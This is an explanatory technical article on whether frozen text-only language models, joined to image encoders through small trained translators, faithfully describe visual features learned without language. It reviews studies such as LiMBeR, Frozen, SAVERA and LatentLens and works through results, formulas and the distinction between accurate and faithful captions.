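# Can a frozen language model faithfully describe visual features that were never learned from language?

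## What is being asked, and how is a visual feature given to a text-only model?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. BEIT, an encoder that researchers at Microsoft and the Harbin Institute of Technology released in 2021, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each patch. Together, these vectors form the picture's representation. It contains enough information for a simple classifier to often identify the main object, but a person who read its roughly 150,000 numbers would learn nothing about the picture.

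Researchers who study encoders look for features in these numbers. A feature is a property that the representation encodes, such as "striped". The word also refers to the single neuron, or the direction in the space of vectors, that encodes the property. The standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on representations to find out whether they encode a chosen property. A probe for stripes can detect only stripes, so researchers have to guess in advance what the encoder might have learned. A different approach is to pass the representation to a language model and have it write a description, which isn't limited to properties chosen in advance.

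A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A text-only language model is trained on text and never on images. A translator, a small trained network, converts the encoder's representation into vectors of the kind the language model takes as input. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the translator trains.

A language model produces fluent sentences whatever vectors it receives. If it outputs "a striped animal in long grass", the stripes may come from the representation or from patterns the model learned from English text about animals and grass. It is therefore unclear whether the sentence faithfully describes the vector. This matters for methods such as TExplain, which uses descriptions of this kind to look for the properties an image classifier relies on. The hardest case is when the encoder never trained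 on text and the language model never trained on images.

### How much language an encoder has met

Encoders differ in how much language was used to train them. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) sorted three encoders by this difference, then connected each to the same language model with LiMBeR, a translator that is a single linear map.

BEIT is at the bottom of the scale because its training used no language. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, trained it to predict hidden parts of pictures. A separate network first assigns each patch of a picture one of 8,192 codes, which that network learned by compressing and reconstructing pictures. Training then hides about 40% of the patches, and BEIT has to predict their codes from the remaining patches. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but Bao and colleagues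 didn't use the labels.

Meta's DINOv2 belongs to the same grade but is trained differently. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) ran two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same image. They trained the student to match the teacher's output and set the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's. In a further objective, similar to BEIT's, the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match what the teacher computes for those patches from the full image.

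One grade up are ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Merullo and colleagues used NF-ResNet-50, a network trained to pick the right class for a photograph from a fixed list. The network never receives words, because each class is only an index in the list. But the classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so the network is trained to separate two photographs exactly when WordNet puts them in different categories. Unlike BEIT's training, this directly rewards an encoder for separating squirrels from rabbits.

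CLIP was trained with the most language of the three. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, reports training on 400 million image-text pairs. The training aligns images and texts in a shared vector space, so anything regularly mentioned in captions has a good chance of being represented.

Different versions of the same encoder can have different grades. *Teaching Matters* (2022) points out that BEIT was released both before fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, when it was language-free, and after, when it had learned class names. Merullo and colleagues tested both kinds and rightly kept them apart, because a result obtained with the fine-tuned version is not evidence about encoders without language.

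Training with language seems to change what kind of information a visual representation contains more than how rich it is. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same architecture on the same data, until both reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's representations captured object categories and text in the image, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language-free encoders on two billion web images and CLIP encoders on the same images with their texts, then compared them on 16 benchmarks of questions about pictures. From five billion parameters upwards, the language-free encoders could beat CLIP on average. However, Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model that answered the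 questions, so their result shows that a language model can use the information in these encoders if it can adapt to them, but leaves open whether a frozen one can.

Even a vision model trained without text can depend on language through the choice of its training images. Oquab and colleagues assembled the training images for DINOv2 by searching 1.2 billion web pictures for those that looked most like the pictures in curated collections, including ImageNet-22k. Their pipeline used no text or metadata, but ImageNet is organised by WordNet's categories, so nouns influenced which pictures DINOv2 trained on. The same is true of BEIT.

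The other qualification is that an encoder trained only on images is still exposed to written words, as pixels, because photographs contain shop signs, labels and screenshots. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether encoders learn anything about meaning from this. They printed 1,561 words, names and made-up words on 96 background photographs, subtracted the representation of a matched image with scrambled lettering, and averaged the differences to get one vector per word. In the two largest models of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% in the CLIP model and 0.6% expected by chance. For more than half of the 200 class names tested, such as "tiger", the word's vector in one of these DINOv3 models was closer to photographs of the right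 class than to those of any other of the 1,000 classes.

Gjølbye and colleagues could not establish where this comes from. DINOv3's images are mostly public Instagram posts, which often contain text, and words that appear together in one image would supply the kind of co-occurrence that text models learn from. Among the older encoders, DINOv2 scored between 0 and 2% on capitals, no better than a network with random weights, and so did MAE, which, like BEIT, learns by filling in masked patches. The label "language-free" therefore holds for DINOv2, at least for the meaning of printed words, but we cannot assume it holds for every newer model trained without captions.

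### From an image to a sentence

The pipeline has three parts. The encoder $E$ maps an image $x$ to a representation $z = E(x)$. The translator $T$ maps $z$ to $n$ vectors $T(z)$, each with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model then writes text that continues from $T(z)$.

The last step works because a language model's layers operate on vectors rather than words. The model first looks up each token of the input text in a table and replaces it with the corresponding vector. In GPT-J, the language model that Merullo and colleagues used, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The architecture doesn't require these vectors to come from the table, so one can skip the lookup and insert any 4,096 numbers, including ones that match no token in the vocabulary. A vector inserted this way is called a soft prompt.

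Given the soft prompt, the language model does what it always does. It assigns a probability to every possible next token,

$$p(t_k \mid T(z),\, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}$ are the tokens so far. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Merullo and colleagues also put the words "A picture of" after the soft prompt, because this tended to produce better captions.

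The translator can be tiny compared with the two networks it connects. The larger version of BEIT produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The linear map that converts each vector to 4,096 numbers has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-J's six billion. These weights start out random, so the soft prompt is at first meaningless to the language model. Training then adjusts them using images with captions.

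Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, give the training objective for the case in which the encoder and the language model are both frozen. For $N$ pairs of an image and its caption, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \log p\big(t^{(i)}_k \mid T(z^{(i)}),\, t^{(i)}_1, \dots, t^{(i)}_{k-1}\big).$$

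Here $t^{(i)}_k$ is the $k$-th token of the true caption for image $i$. This token adds 0.69 to the loss if the language model gives it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the translator weights to make the true captions as probable as possible.

To improve the translator, one needs to know how each of its weights affects the loss, and the loss arises at the far end of the language model. For a linear translator with weight matrix $W$, which turns the $j$-th vector of the representation into the soft-prompt vector $s_j = W z_j$, the chain rule gives

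$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}\, z_j^{\top}.$$

The factor $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial s_j$ is the direction in which a small change to the soft prompt would raise the loss fastest. The training program computes it by backpropagation, starting from the error on the caption and working back through the language model to the input. The language model's weights are constants in this calculation. The program then adjusts only $W$, moving it against the gradient. The frozen language model still affects training, because it determines at every step which soft prompts would make the caption more likely.

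Koh and colleagues trained their system this way on about 3.1 million captioned images in one day on a single graphics card, with 97% of all parameters frozen. They also trained two more linear maps and the vector of one added token so that the system could retrieve images. They used CLIP as the encoder, so they did not test the language-free case.

Even if the encoder has learned from images alone and the language model from text alone, the translator has trained on millions of images paired with captions written by people, so the complete system is not free of language. A language-free encoder guarantees only that no word influenced which features the representation contains. The translator can connect those features to English, but it cannot add a distinction that the encoder does not make. However, it can learn which words usually go with a certain kind of picture, and a more powerful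 translator can learn more of these associations, which is one reason to prefer a linear map.

### Frozen and its encoder

The approach goes back to Frozen, a system that Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). They took a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on a public collection of web text, and kept its weights fixed. They put an NF-ResNet-50 encoder in front of it, with a linear layer that turned the encoder's output into two soft-prompt vectors, which worked better than one or four. They described the design as an extension of prefix tuning, which trains one constant soft prompt to steer a language model towards a task such as summarising. In Frozen, the soft prompt changes with the image.

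Freezing the language model improved accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Frozen answered 29.5% of the questions correctly without worked examples and 38.2% with four. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues let the language model's weights change during the caption training, the scores fell to 24.0% and 29.2%. They attribute the drop to how few captions there were compared with the text the model had learned from.

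They also trained a version on blacked-out images to get a blind baseline, the score a language model reaches without any representation. It scored 26.2% without examples and 33.3% with four. The images therefore added only three to five percentage points, and a system with no picture could get most of the correct answers. The 38.2% figure alone overstates how much visual information came through.

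Frozen does not answer the question about separately trained models, because its encoder was trained through the language model. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues started the encoder from random weights and trained it on about three million captioned images, using gradients passed back through the language model. The encoder therefore learned whatever made the captions more probable under that particular model. Its features come directly from language, even though it never processed text, so it would not be surprising if the language model described them well. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the encoder as well and training only the map between the two models.

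### Text-only models as an experimental condition

In 2021 large language models were normally text-only. Recent open models may not be, and someone who repeats these experiments with one may not notice the difference. For example, Qwen lists "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" on the page for its 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which means the model learned from images and text together. Using the base model, the version before assistant training, does not avoid the problem, because Qwen describes its training the same way.

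OpenAI's two gpt-oss models qualify. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls them text-only, and the longer document *gpt oss* states that they were pre-trained on trillions of tokens of text and nothing else. The training data is what counts, because a model that accepts only text as input could still have learned from images earlier.

A text-only model can still contain information about how things look. Squirrels are described in web text as small and furry with bushy tails, and a model trained on enough of it can write about squirrels at length. "Text-only" guarantees only that no images were used to form the model's vectors for these words.

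### Accurate and faithful descriptions

A description is accurate if it is true of the image, and faithful if its content is present in the representation and depends on it. Descriptions often have both properties, and when one has only a single property, it is easy to mistake that property for the other.

Suppose an encoder registers size and fur but gives the same representation for a squirrel and a rabbit in the same pose, and the image shows a squirrel. (Merullo and colleagues use this pair of animals to illustrate near misses in captions.)

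Suppose the language model writes "squirrel". This is accurate but not faithful, because the representation would be the same if the squirrel were a rabbit, and the model would be just as likely to write "squirrel". Part of what the word implies, a small animal with fur, does come from the representation, but the choice of squirrel over rabbit is hallucinated, even though it happens to be true.

"Rabbit" is inaccurate, and it is unfaithful for the same reason "squirrel" is. The same process produced both words, and "squirrel" was correct only by luck. "Small furry animal" is accurate, and it is also faithful if the words depend on the representation. A language model that wrote "small furry animal" for every picture would also be right about this one, but its output would provide no information about the encoder.

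The caption loss does not favour the faithful answer here, because people who write captions can see which animal it is, and few of them write "small furry animal". If 60% of the training images with this representation have captions that mention a squirrel and 40% have captions that mention a rabbit, the loss is lowest when the language model gives "squirrel" a probability of 0.6 and "rabbit" 0.4. A system that always picks the likelier word would write "squirrel" for every squirrel and every rabbit, and would get a perfect score on a test that used only squirrel photographs.

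A description can also be faithful but inaccurate. If the image shows a plush toy and the encoder represents it just as it represents a live animal, then "small furry animal" is wrong about the image but correct about the representation. That description would be an error as a caption, but it is useful for finding out what the encoder has learned.

Common measures of caption quality measure accuracy by comparing the output with the image or with human-written captions. Merullo and colleagues, in their test on animal photographs, count a caption as correct if it contains the animal's name. Under this rule, the lucky guess "squirrel" is correct and "small furry animal" is not, even though it is the only one of the three answers that keeps to what the encoder registered.

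## How much gets through from an encoder that never saw language?

Merullo and colleagues ran the first clean test of an encoder trained without language. They froze both the image encoder and GPT-J, so all information about a picture had to reach GPT-J through one trained matrix. They trained a separate matrix for each encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which contains about three million captioned web images. Each matrix was trained for 15,000 steps of 2,048 image-caption pairs, or roughly ten passes through the dataset.

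They compared BEIT with the ImageNet-trained ResNet and CLIP. They also tested a copy of BEIT fine-tuned on class labels, and two encoders with random weights, which show what the rest of the pipeline achieves when the encoder has learned nothing. A dash in the table means they gave no figure.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Vectors in the soft prompt | Caption score on COCO (CIDEr-D) | Captions with the right animal | Questions answered correctly after four examples |
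|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image (blind) | – | 0 | – | – | 37.0% |
| Random ResNet | untrained | 2 | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| Random BEIT | untrained | 196 | 5.2 | – | – |
| BEIT | none | 196 | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| ResNet | class labels | 2 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | class labels | 196 | 51.0 | – | – |
| CLIP | captions | 144 | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

### Captions with and without labels

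COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, each with several captions written by people. CIDEr-D scores a generated caption by the words and short phrases it shares with the human captions. It gives more weight to those that are rare in other captions, so "zebra" counts more than "standing".

BEIT scores 22.3, more than four times as high as either random encoder. A text-only model can therefore write partly correct captions from the vectors of an encoder trained without labels or captions, using only a linear map to connect the two. But BEIT scores far below the ResNet and CLIP.

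The gap is smaller on CLIPScore, which uses a CLIP model to compute how well a caption fits the image and gives credit for near misses such as "lake" for a pool. BEIT scores 63.6, the ResNet 68.9 and CLIP 76.2, while the random encoders score about 49. BEIT thus covers about half the distance from a random encoder to CLIP, compared with only about a third on CIDEr-D. This fits what Merullo and colleagues saw in the captions, where GPT-J with BEIT often wrote something vague or named a related but wrong object.

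The most informative comparison is between the two trained versions of BEIT. They have the same architecture, give GPT-J the same number of vectors and learned from the same ImageNet-22k images (a large version of ImageNet). The fine-tuned version also trained on the labels of those images, and its caption score is 51.0, compared with 22.3 for the other version. The labels correspond to English nouns, and captions consist largely of such nouns.

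Freezing doesn't seem to cause the low scores. When Merullo and colleagues let the ResNet's weights change during caption training, its score fell from 36.2 to 35.3. They also trained their own copy of MAGMA, an earlier system that adjusts the encoder and adds small trainable layers to the language model. MAGMA scored 47.5 with a CLIP encoder, while the fully frozen version scored 54.9 with the same encoder. They did not try this with BEIT, so a language-free encoder might gain more from it.

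We can learn little from caption scores about some kinds of feature, such as colour. On SPICE, a measure that scores objects, attributes and relations separately, BEIT gets 0.45 out of 100 for colours, the ResNet 0.42 and CLIP 0.75. With all three encoders, hardly any captions contain a correct colour, so BEIT's low score doesn't show that its vectors lack colour information.

### How close are the wrong animals?

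Merullo and colleagues had GPT-J caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal to find out what information it still receives when it doesn't produce the exact word. With BEIT as the image encoder, GPT-J named the animal correctly 13% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between animals. It wrote the right name for 85% of the horses, 77% of the zebras and 75% of the tigers, but for almost none of the hamsters, raccoons, chimpanzees or giant pandas.

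A caption that calls a dalmatian a "dog" is true but counts as a mistake. With CLIP, GPT-J named only 2% of the dalmatians and none of the polar bears or Persian cats. Because the rule is this strict, the 13% understates the captions' accuracy, although the same rule applied to every encoder.

Merullo and colleagues argue that the mistakes are close to the truth. They measured closeness by Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on where two words stand in WordNet's hierarchy:

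$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a)+d(b)}$$

Here $d$ is the depth of a word below the top of the hierarchy, and $c$ is the most specific category that contains both $a$ and $b$. The score for each caption that didn't name the right animal is based on the word closest to the right answer. These scores averaged 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for the ResNet and 0.79 for CLIP.

These numbers are high partly because all fifty animals are placental mammals, a category already deep in WordNet. Counting the top as level 1, placental mammals are at level 11, squirrels and elephants at level 13, and rabbits at level 14. A squirrel therefore scores as more similar to an elephant (22/26, or 0.85) than to a rabbit (22/27, or 0.81).

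Merullo and colleagues also scored animals picked at random, which averaged 0.76. BEIT's mistakes average 0.80, only 0.04 higher. For ten of the fifty animals they score below random picks, for example the humpback whale (0.66 against 0.73) and the walrus (0.72 against 0.78). The comparison is somewhat unfair to BEIT, because its average includes captions that mention no animal, which presumably lower it. WordNet is also a poor measure of visual resemblance. A shark looks more like a whale than a cow does, but WordNet puts the cow closer to the whale. Even so, BEIT's average is weak evidence that its wrong animals resemble the right ones.

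A second measure uses 85 properties that the dataset lists for each animal, such as "claws", "stripes" and "jungle". It scores how well the properties of the animals named in the captions match those of the animal in the picture. Animals picked at random score 0.71, the random ResNet 0.74, BEIT 0.89, the ResNet 0.96 and CLIP 0.98. BEIT's lead over random is larger on this measure, but the measure also includes captions that name the right animal, which match perfectly.

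BEIT's vectors carry some information about what a mammal is like, but not reliably for every species. Among the animals that GPT-J almost never named correctly from these vectors, hamsters score 0.83 against 0.70 for a random pick, and raccoons score 0.85 against 0.76. Chimpanzees and collies, however, score below a random pick, at 0.83 against 0.86 and 0.80 against 0.84.

There is better evidence that broader categories get through. Merullo and colleagues applied Wu-Palmer similarity to the fifty most common nouns in COCO's captions, which range from people to vehicles, so random pairs score only about 0.4. GPT-J used the exact noun less often with BEIT than with the ResNet or CLIP. But in four of five groups of nouns, the closest word it wrote was about as similar to the correct noun as with the other two encoders. When it missed "bus", for example, it tended to name another vehicle.

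### Does the encoder or the translator lose the detail?

GPT-J might fail to write "hamster" either because BEIT doesn't separate hamsters from other small animals or because the linear map doesn't pass that difference on in a form GPT-J can use. Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes to tell these cases apart. If a probe can identify a category from the representation, the encoder has preserved that information.

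Merullo and colleagues found that BEIT generally encodes fine categories less well than the ResNet and CLIP, though far better than a random network. Part of the loss therefore happens in the encoder. Still, BEIT does encode fine categories to a considerable degree. On COCO's 80 object types, Merullo and colleagues describe its categories as "strong, but weaker" than those of the other two. If BEIT encoded only coarse properties, one would expect it to be further behind on the 80 types than on the 12 broad groups they belong to, but the gap was not noticeably larger.

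On CIFAR-100, a set of images 32 pixels wide in 100 classes, BEIT even beat the ResNet. Its probe reached an average F1 score (which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct) of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the ResNet's. Merullo and colleagues suspect that BEIT simply copes better with the blur in such small images.

They also trained probes on the images used for the captioning, with labels made by searching the captions for object names, which makes the comparison between probe and translator fairer. For the ResNet and CLIP, GPT-J generally named the objects that the probe could recognise. The comparison failed for BEIT. On COCO's photographs, the probe trained on web images did much worse than the one trained on COCO, and the captions named objects more reliably than the probe detected them. The probes show that BEIT is weaker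 at separating categories, but they don't show what share of the object names missing from its captions was lost in the linear map.

### Why BEIT does worse than no image at all

In the question-answering test, GPT-J gets four worked examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer, and then a new question to answer. With BEIT's vectors it answered 31.7% correctly, compared with 37.0% for the blind baseline and 37.4% with the random ResNet. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEIT's representations don't match the categories of language well enough to answer questions. That could explain why BEIT's vectors don't help, but it doesn't explain why GPT-J scores lower with them than with no visual input.

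The soft prompts differ greatly in length, and Merullo and colleagues state that they did not have the computing power to control for this. They expected little effect, because prompt length had mattered little for Frozen. But Frozen's developers had tried only one, two and four vectors. With five pictures in the input, BEIT contributes 980 vectors and the ResNet ten. The results by question type, in percent correct, suggest that this matters:

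| Question begins with | Blind | Random ResNet | BEIT | ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how many" | 33.6 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| "is this" | 62.4 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| "what sport is" | 22.0 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| "what room is" | 15.0 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| "what animal is" | 10.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |

On counting and yes-or-no questions, a system can do well by guessing common answers. Both encoders with long soft prompts score below the blind baseline on these questions. One of them is CLIP, which was trained with language, so a lack of language can't explain its low score. The MAGMA copy, which gives GPT-J as many CLIP vectors but adds trained layers to GPT-J, answered 32% of the "how many" questions correctly, against 23.3% for the frozen version. Hundreds of unfamiliar vectors probably disturb a frozen model's ability to follow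 the examples. These results can't confirm that, because the question-answering test didn't include a random encoder with 196 vectors.

BEIT scores higher than both the blind baseline and the random ResNet on questions about the kind of sport, room or animal, and it matches the trained ResNet on sports. These questions are rare in the test (about 1,100 are on sports, while 20,000 begin with "how many"), so they barely affect BEIT's overall score of 31.7%. That score is therefore a poor measure of how much visual information gets through, but it does show that the frozen model answers questions less accurately overall with BEIT's vectors than with no visual input.

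### Newer language-free encoders

BEIT dates from 2021 and was trained on the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet-22k, so its weakness might not be typical of encoders trained without language. The encoders that Fan and colleagues trained on web images are much stronger. Their largest, a 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO model, averaged 55.2 on the sixteen question-answering benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and 47.9 for DINOv2. More data and larger models closed a gap that many researchers had attributed to the lack of language training.

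The language model in these tests did not stay frozen. Fan and colleagues first trained only a small translator between Web-DINO and Llama 3, a text-only model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the translator and Llama 3 together before measuring the scores. Llama 3 could therefore adapt to Web-DINO's vectors, which GPT-J could not do with BEIT's.

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, did keep both the image encoder and the language model frozen. They connected DINOv2 to Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model built on the text-only Llama 2, and trained the translator between them only on CC3M, as Merullo and colleagues did. The captions scored 28.6 on COCO with a linear translator, 46.9 with two layers and a nonlinear step between them, and 56.2 with SAVERA's own method.

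These figures are not directly comparable with LiMBeR's, because the encoder, the language model and the test images all differ. But the study used the same encoder and language model throughout, and a better translator nearly doubled the score, so the linear map was responsible for much of DINOv2's shortfall. The share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the picture also fell, from 21.6% with the linear map to 9.1% with SAVERA.

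SAVERA's translator is much larger than a linear map. It first uses a sparse encoder, which it also applies to text, to convert DINOv2's vectors into 16,384 candidate features, few of which are active at a time. A nonlinear network then maps these features to ones that match the caption's features, and a decoder turns the result into a soft prompt. Another module corrects the soft prompt using the original visual features and the user's request. Even without this module, the path from image to soft prompt has about 180 million trained weights, about forty times as many as LiMBeR's map for BEIT. Because a larger translator can also learn more associations between pictures and words, some of the gain in accuracy may come from better guessing.

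Shen and colleagues also measured what the translation loses by training matching probes on DINOv2's features and on the translated ones. The score fell from 66.6 to 59.8 for recognising objects and from 57.4 to 52.5 for counting. The largest drop, from 76.1 to 65.5, was for judging where objects are relative to each other. Some details in DINOv2's vectors are therefore harder to recover after the translation, even though training had adapted the translated features for use in captions.

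The additional module recovers some of this, raising the caption score from 50.1 to 56.2. When Shen and colleagues fed the module visual features from the wrong images, the score dropped to 49.3, so the module does use the picture. But that test left the main soft prompt intact, so we can't tell from it how well Vicuna would do without the right picture. The study has no blind baseline and no random encoder.

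A translator that produces good captions may also still answer questions poorly. One of the other translators in the study scored 51.1 on captions but correctly answered only 57.2% of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, where guessing would get about half right. SAVERA got 82.9% of those questions right, but only 11.0% of questions about the number of objects.

### Language in the choice of images

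WordNet's nouns influenced which images BEIT and DINOv2 trained on, and language also influenced the newer web collections. Fan and colleagues took the two billion images for Web-DINO from MetaCLIP's training data, which consists of image-text pairs. They removed the texts before training, but an image could only be in the collection if it had come with text.

They also show how much the choice of training images matters. They used SmolVLM2, a model trained on images and text, to pick out the pictures that contain writing, and then trained new language-free encoders on those pictures. On benchmarks that require reading text and charts, a 2-billion-parameter encoder trained on the full collection scored 26.8, while one trained only on the 1.3% of pictures with charts, tables or documents scored 40.4. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the full collection with captions, scored 36.1.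 Neither language-free encoder was trained on text, but SmolVLM2 selected the second one's images, so language still influenced its training data.

Selecting training images affects which things an encoder sees and how often, while training on labels or captions also rewards it for telling particular things apart. The two versions of BEIT help separate these influences, because both learned from images selected partly using WordNet's nouns. The version trained without labels scored 22.3 on captions, and the version trained with labels scored 51.0. So for naming everyday objects, selecting images by noun helped BEIT far less than training it on the nouns' classes did. The selection may still account for some of the 22.3, and measuring how much would require training the same encoder on images chosen without using words.

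## What happens inside the language model when it reads a visual feature?

Caption scores measure only a language model's output, so they don't show where a vector from an image becomes a word. The translator might produce vectors close to those of suitable words, which GPT-J would then process like ordinary text. Or the soft prompt might not correspond to any words until GPT-J's own layers have processed it. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, using the version of LiMBeR that joins BEIT to GPT-J. The linear map is the only part of that system that was trained on images together with text.

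### Are there words in the soft prompt?

GPT-J's lookup table stores one vector, called an input embedding, for each token. If the translator alone turned visual features into words, the vectors it makes from a photograph of a horse should lie near the embeddings of words such as "horse" or "grass". Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 COCO photographs. They replaced each soft-prompt vector with the five tokens with the nearest embeddings, and used CLIPScore to measure how well these tokens fitted the photograph. They did the same with random vectors.

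The tokens nearest to real soft prompts scored 19.17 on average and those nearest to random vectors 19.22, while nouns from human captions scored 27.89. (These scores are on a different scale from the ones Merullo and colleagues reported.) Comparing the tokens with the wording of human captions also showed practically no difference between real and random vectors. The nearest tokens therefore carry no measurable information about the picture, although GPT-J writes partly correct captions from the real soft prompts. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J.

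### Multimodal neurons

GPT-J has 28 layers. At every position in its input, whether a word or an image patch, it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The other part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. From the hidden state $h$ it computes

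$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h),$$

and the layer adds $m$ to the hidden state. $W_{\text{in}}$ produces 16,384 numbers, and GELU is a function that brings most negative numbers close to zero. Each of the 16,384 numbers is the activation of one neuron. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, stored in $W_{\text{out}}$, to the hidden state, in proportion to its activation.

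Because this vector is fixed, we can multiply it by GPT-J's final matrix, which scores possible next tokens, to see which tokens it scores highest. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the highest-scoring tokens include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

To find the neurons behind a particular caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun $c$ that GPT-J wrote and gave each neuron $k$ the score

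$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the neuron's value at an image patch before GELU, and $y_c$ is the noun's logit, the number that GPT-J converts into a probability. The derivative measures how fast the logit rises as the neuron's value rises. If the value is 2 and the derivative is 0.5, the score is 1, so setting the neuron to zero should lower the logit by about 1. This estimate is exact only if the logit changes linearly with the neuron's value, and Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. But a single backward pass through GPT-J gives the scores of all its roughly 459,000 neurons.

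For each image, Schwettmann and colleagues kept the 100 neurons with the highest scores and listed the ten tokens that each neuron promoted most. About half of these neurons promoted mainly readable English words. The best-fitting list for each image had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, nearly as high as the 23.62 for GPT-J's own captions. But picking the best of many lists raises the score even when the lists are unrelated to the image. When the researchers paired neurons with images at random, the score was still 21.74, so only the remaining 1.7 points reflect a match between the neurons and their images.

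Most of the highest-scoring neurons are between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J, which has another 18 layers after that. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) places them in the "deeper layers", but they are deep only in comparison with the input.

The neurons also respond to particular parts of a picture. Schwettmann and colleagues mapped each neuron's activation on the 196 patches back onto the image and compared the most active area with outlines of the objects. In all twelve object categories tested, these areas matched the outlines better than the most active areas of random neurons from the same layers did. This is good evidence that the activations depend on the representation. GPT-J processes its input in order, and the image patches come before any text, so a neuron's activation at a patch can't be a reaction to a word in the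 caption, such as "horse".

Finally, they disabled up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total. This reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average and changed the content of the captions. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers barely changed that probability.

Schwettmann and colleagues had selected the neurons for their apparent effect on this noun, so some drop was to be expected. The experiment confirms that the heuristic finds neurons GPT-J needs to write the word, but it doesn't show that the representation contained the word's meaning. Suppose again that BEIT represents a squirrel and a rabbit identically. The shared vectors might activate a neuron that makes "squirrel" more likely, and disabling it would remove the word from the caption, just as it would if BEIT could tell the two animals apart. Distinguishing these cases would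 require comparing the neurons behind correct nouns with those behind hallucinated ones.

### Three ways to name an internal vector

The failure to find words in the soft prompt depends on the method used to look for them. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of assigning words to a vector inside a language model. Each method starts with a list of candidate words, each with a reference vector, and returns the words whose reference vectors best match the vector being examined. The methods differ in where the reference vectors come from.

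EmbeddingLens uses the input embeddings, as Schwettmann and colleagues did in their test of the soft prompt. Krojer and colleagues measured the fit between a vector $h$ and a reference vector $r$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of the vectors makes no difference.

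LogitLens multiplies the vector by the output matrix, as if the vector came from the language model's last layer and were being used to predict the next token. (Schwettmann and colleagues used the same multiplication to find the words that a neuron makes more likely.) LogitLens tends to work best in the last layers, and it can return the word that would come next rather than one that describes the vector. In one example, the image contained the printed word "couch", and LogitLens returned "potato".

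Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, takes its reference vectors from words in sentences. A word's input embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, but its hidden state in the later layers also reflects the words before it. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million phrases through each language model and stored up to 20 hidden states per token at each of eight layers, which gave about 2.5 million reference vectors per layer. The phrases came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with people's descriptions of individual regions. LatentLens compares the vector of an image patch with the reference vectors and returns the words with the highest cosine similarity, together with their phrases. For a patch that shows part of a building, it returned "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

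The phrase gives the context of the matched word and may not describe the patch's vector. For one patch from DINOv2, the closest word was "behind", from a long phrase about a pair posing in matching aprons with a large blue car behind them. The patch's vector matched the hidden state of "behind", but it may contain nothing about aprons or a car. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 matches that their automatic judge had accepted, and found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

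### What LatentLens finds for DINOv2

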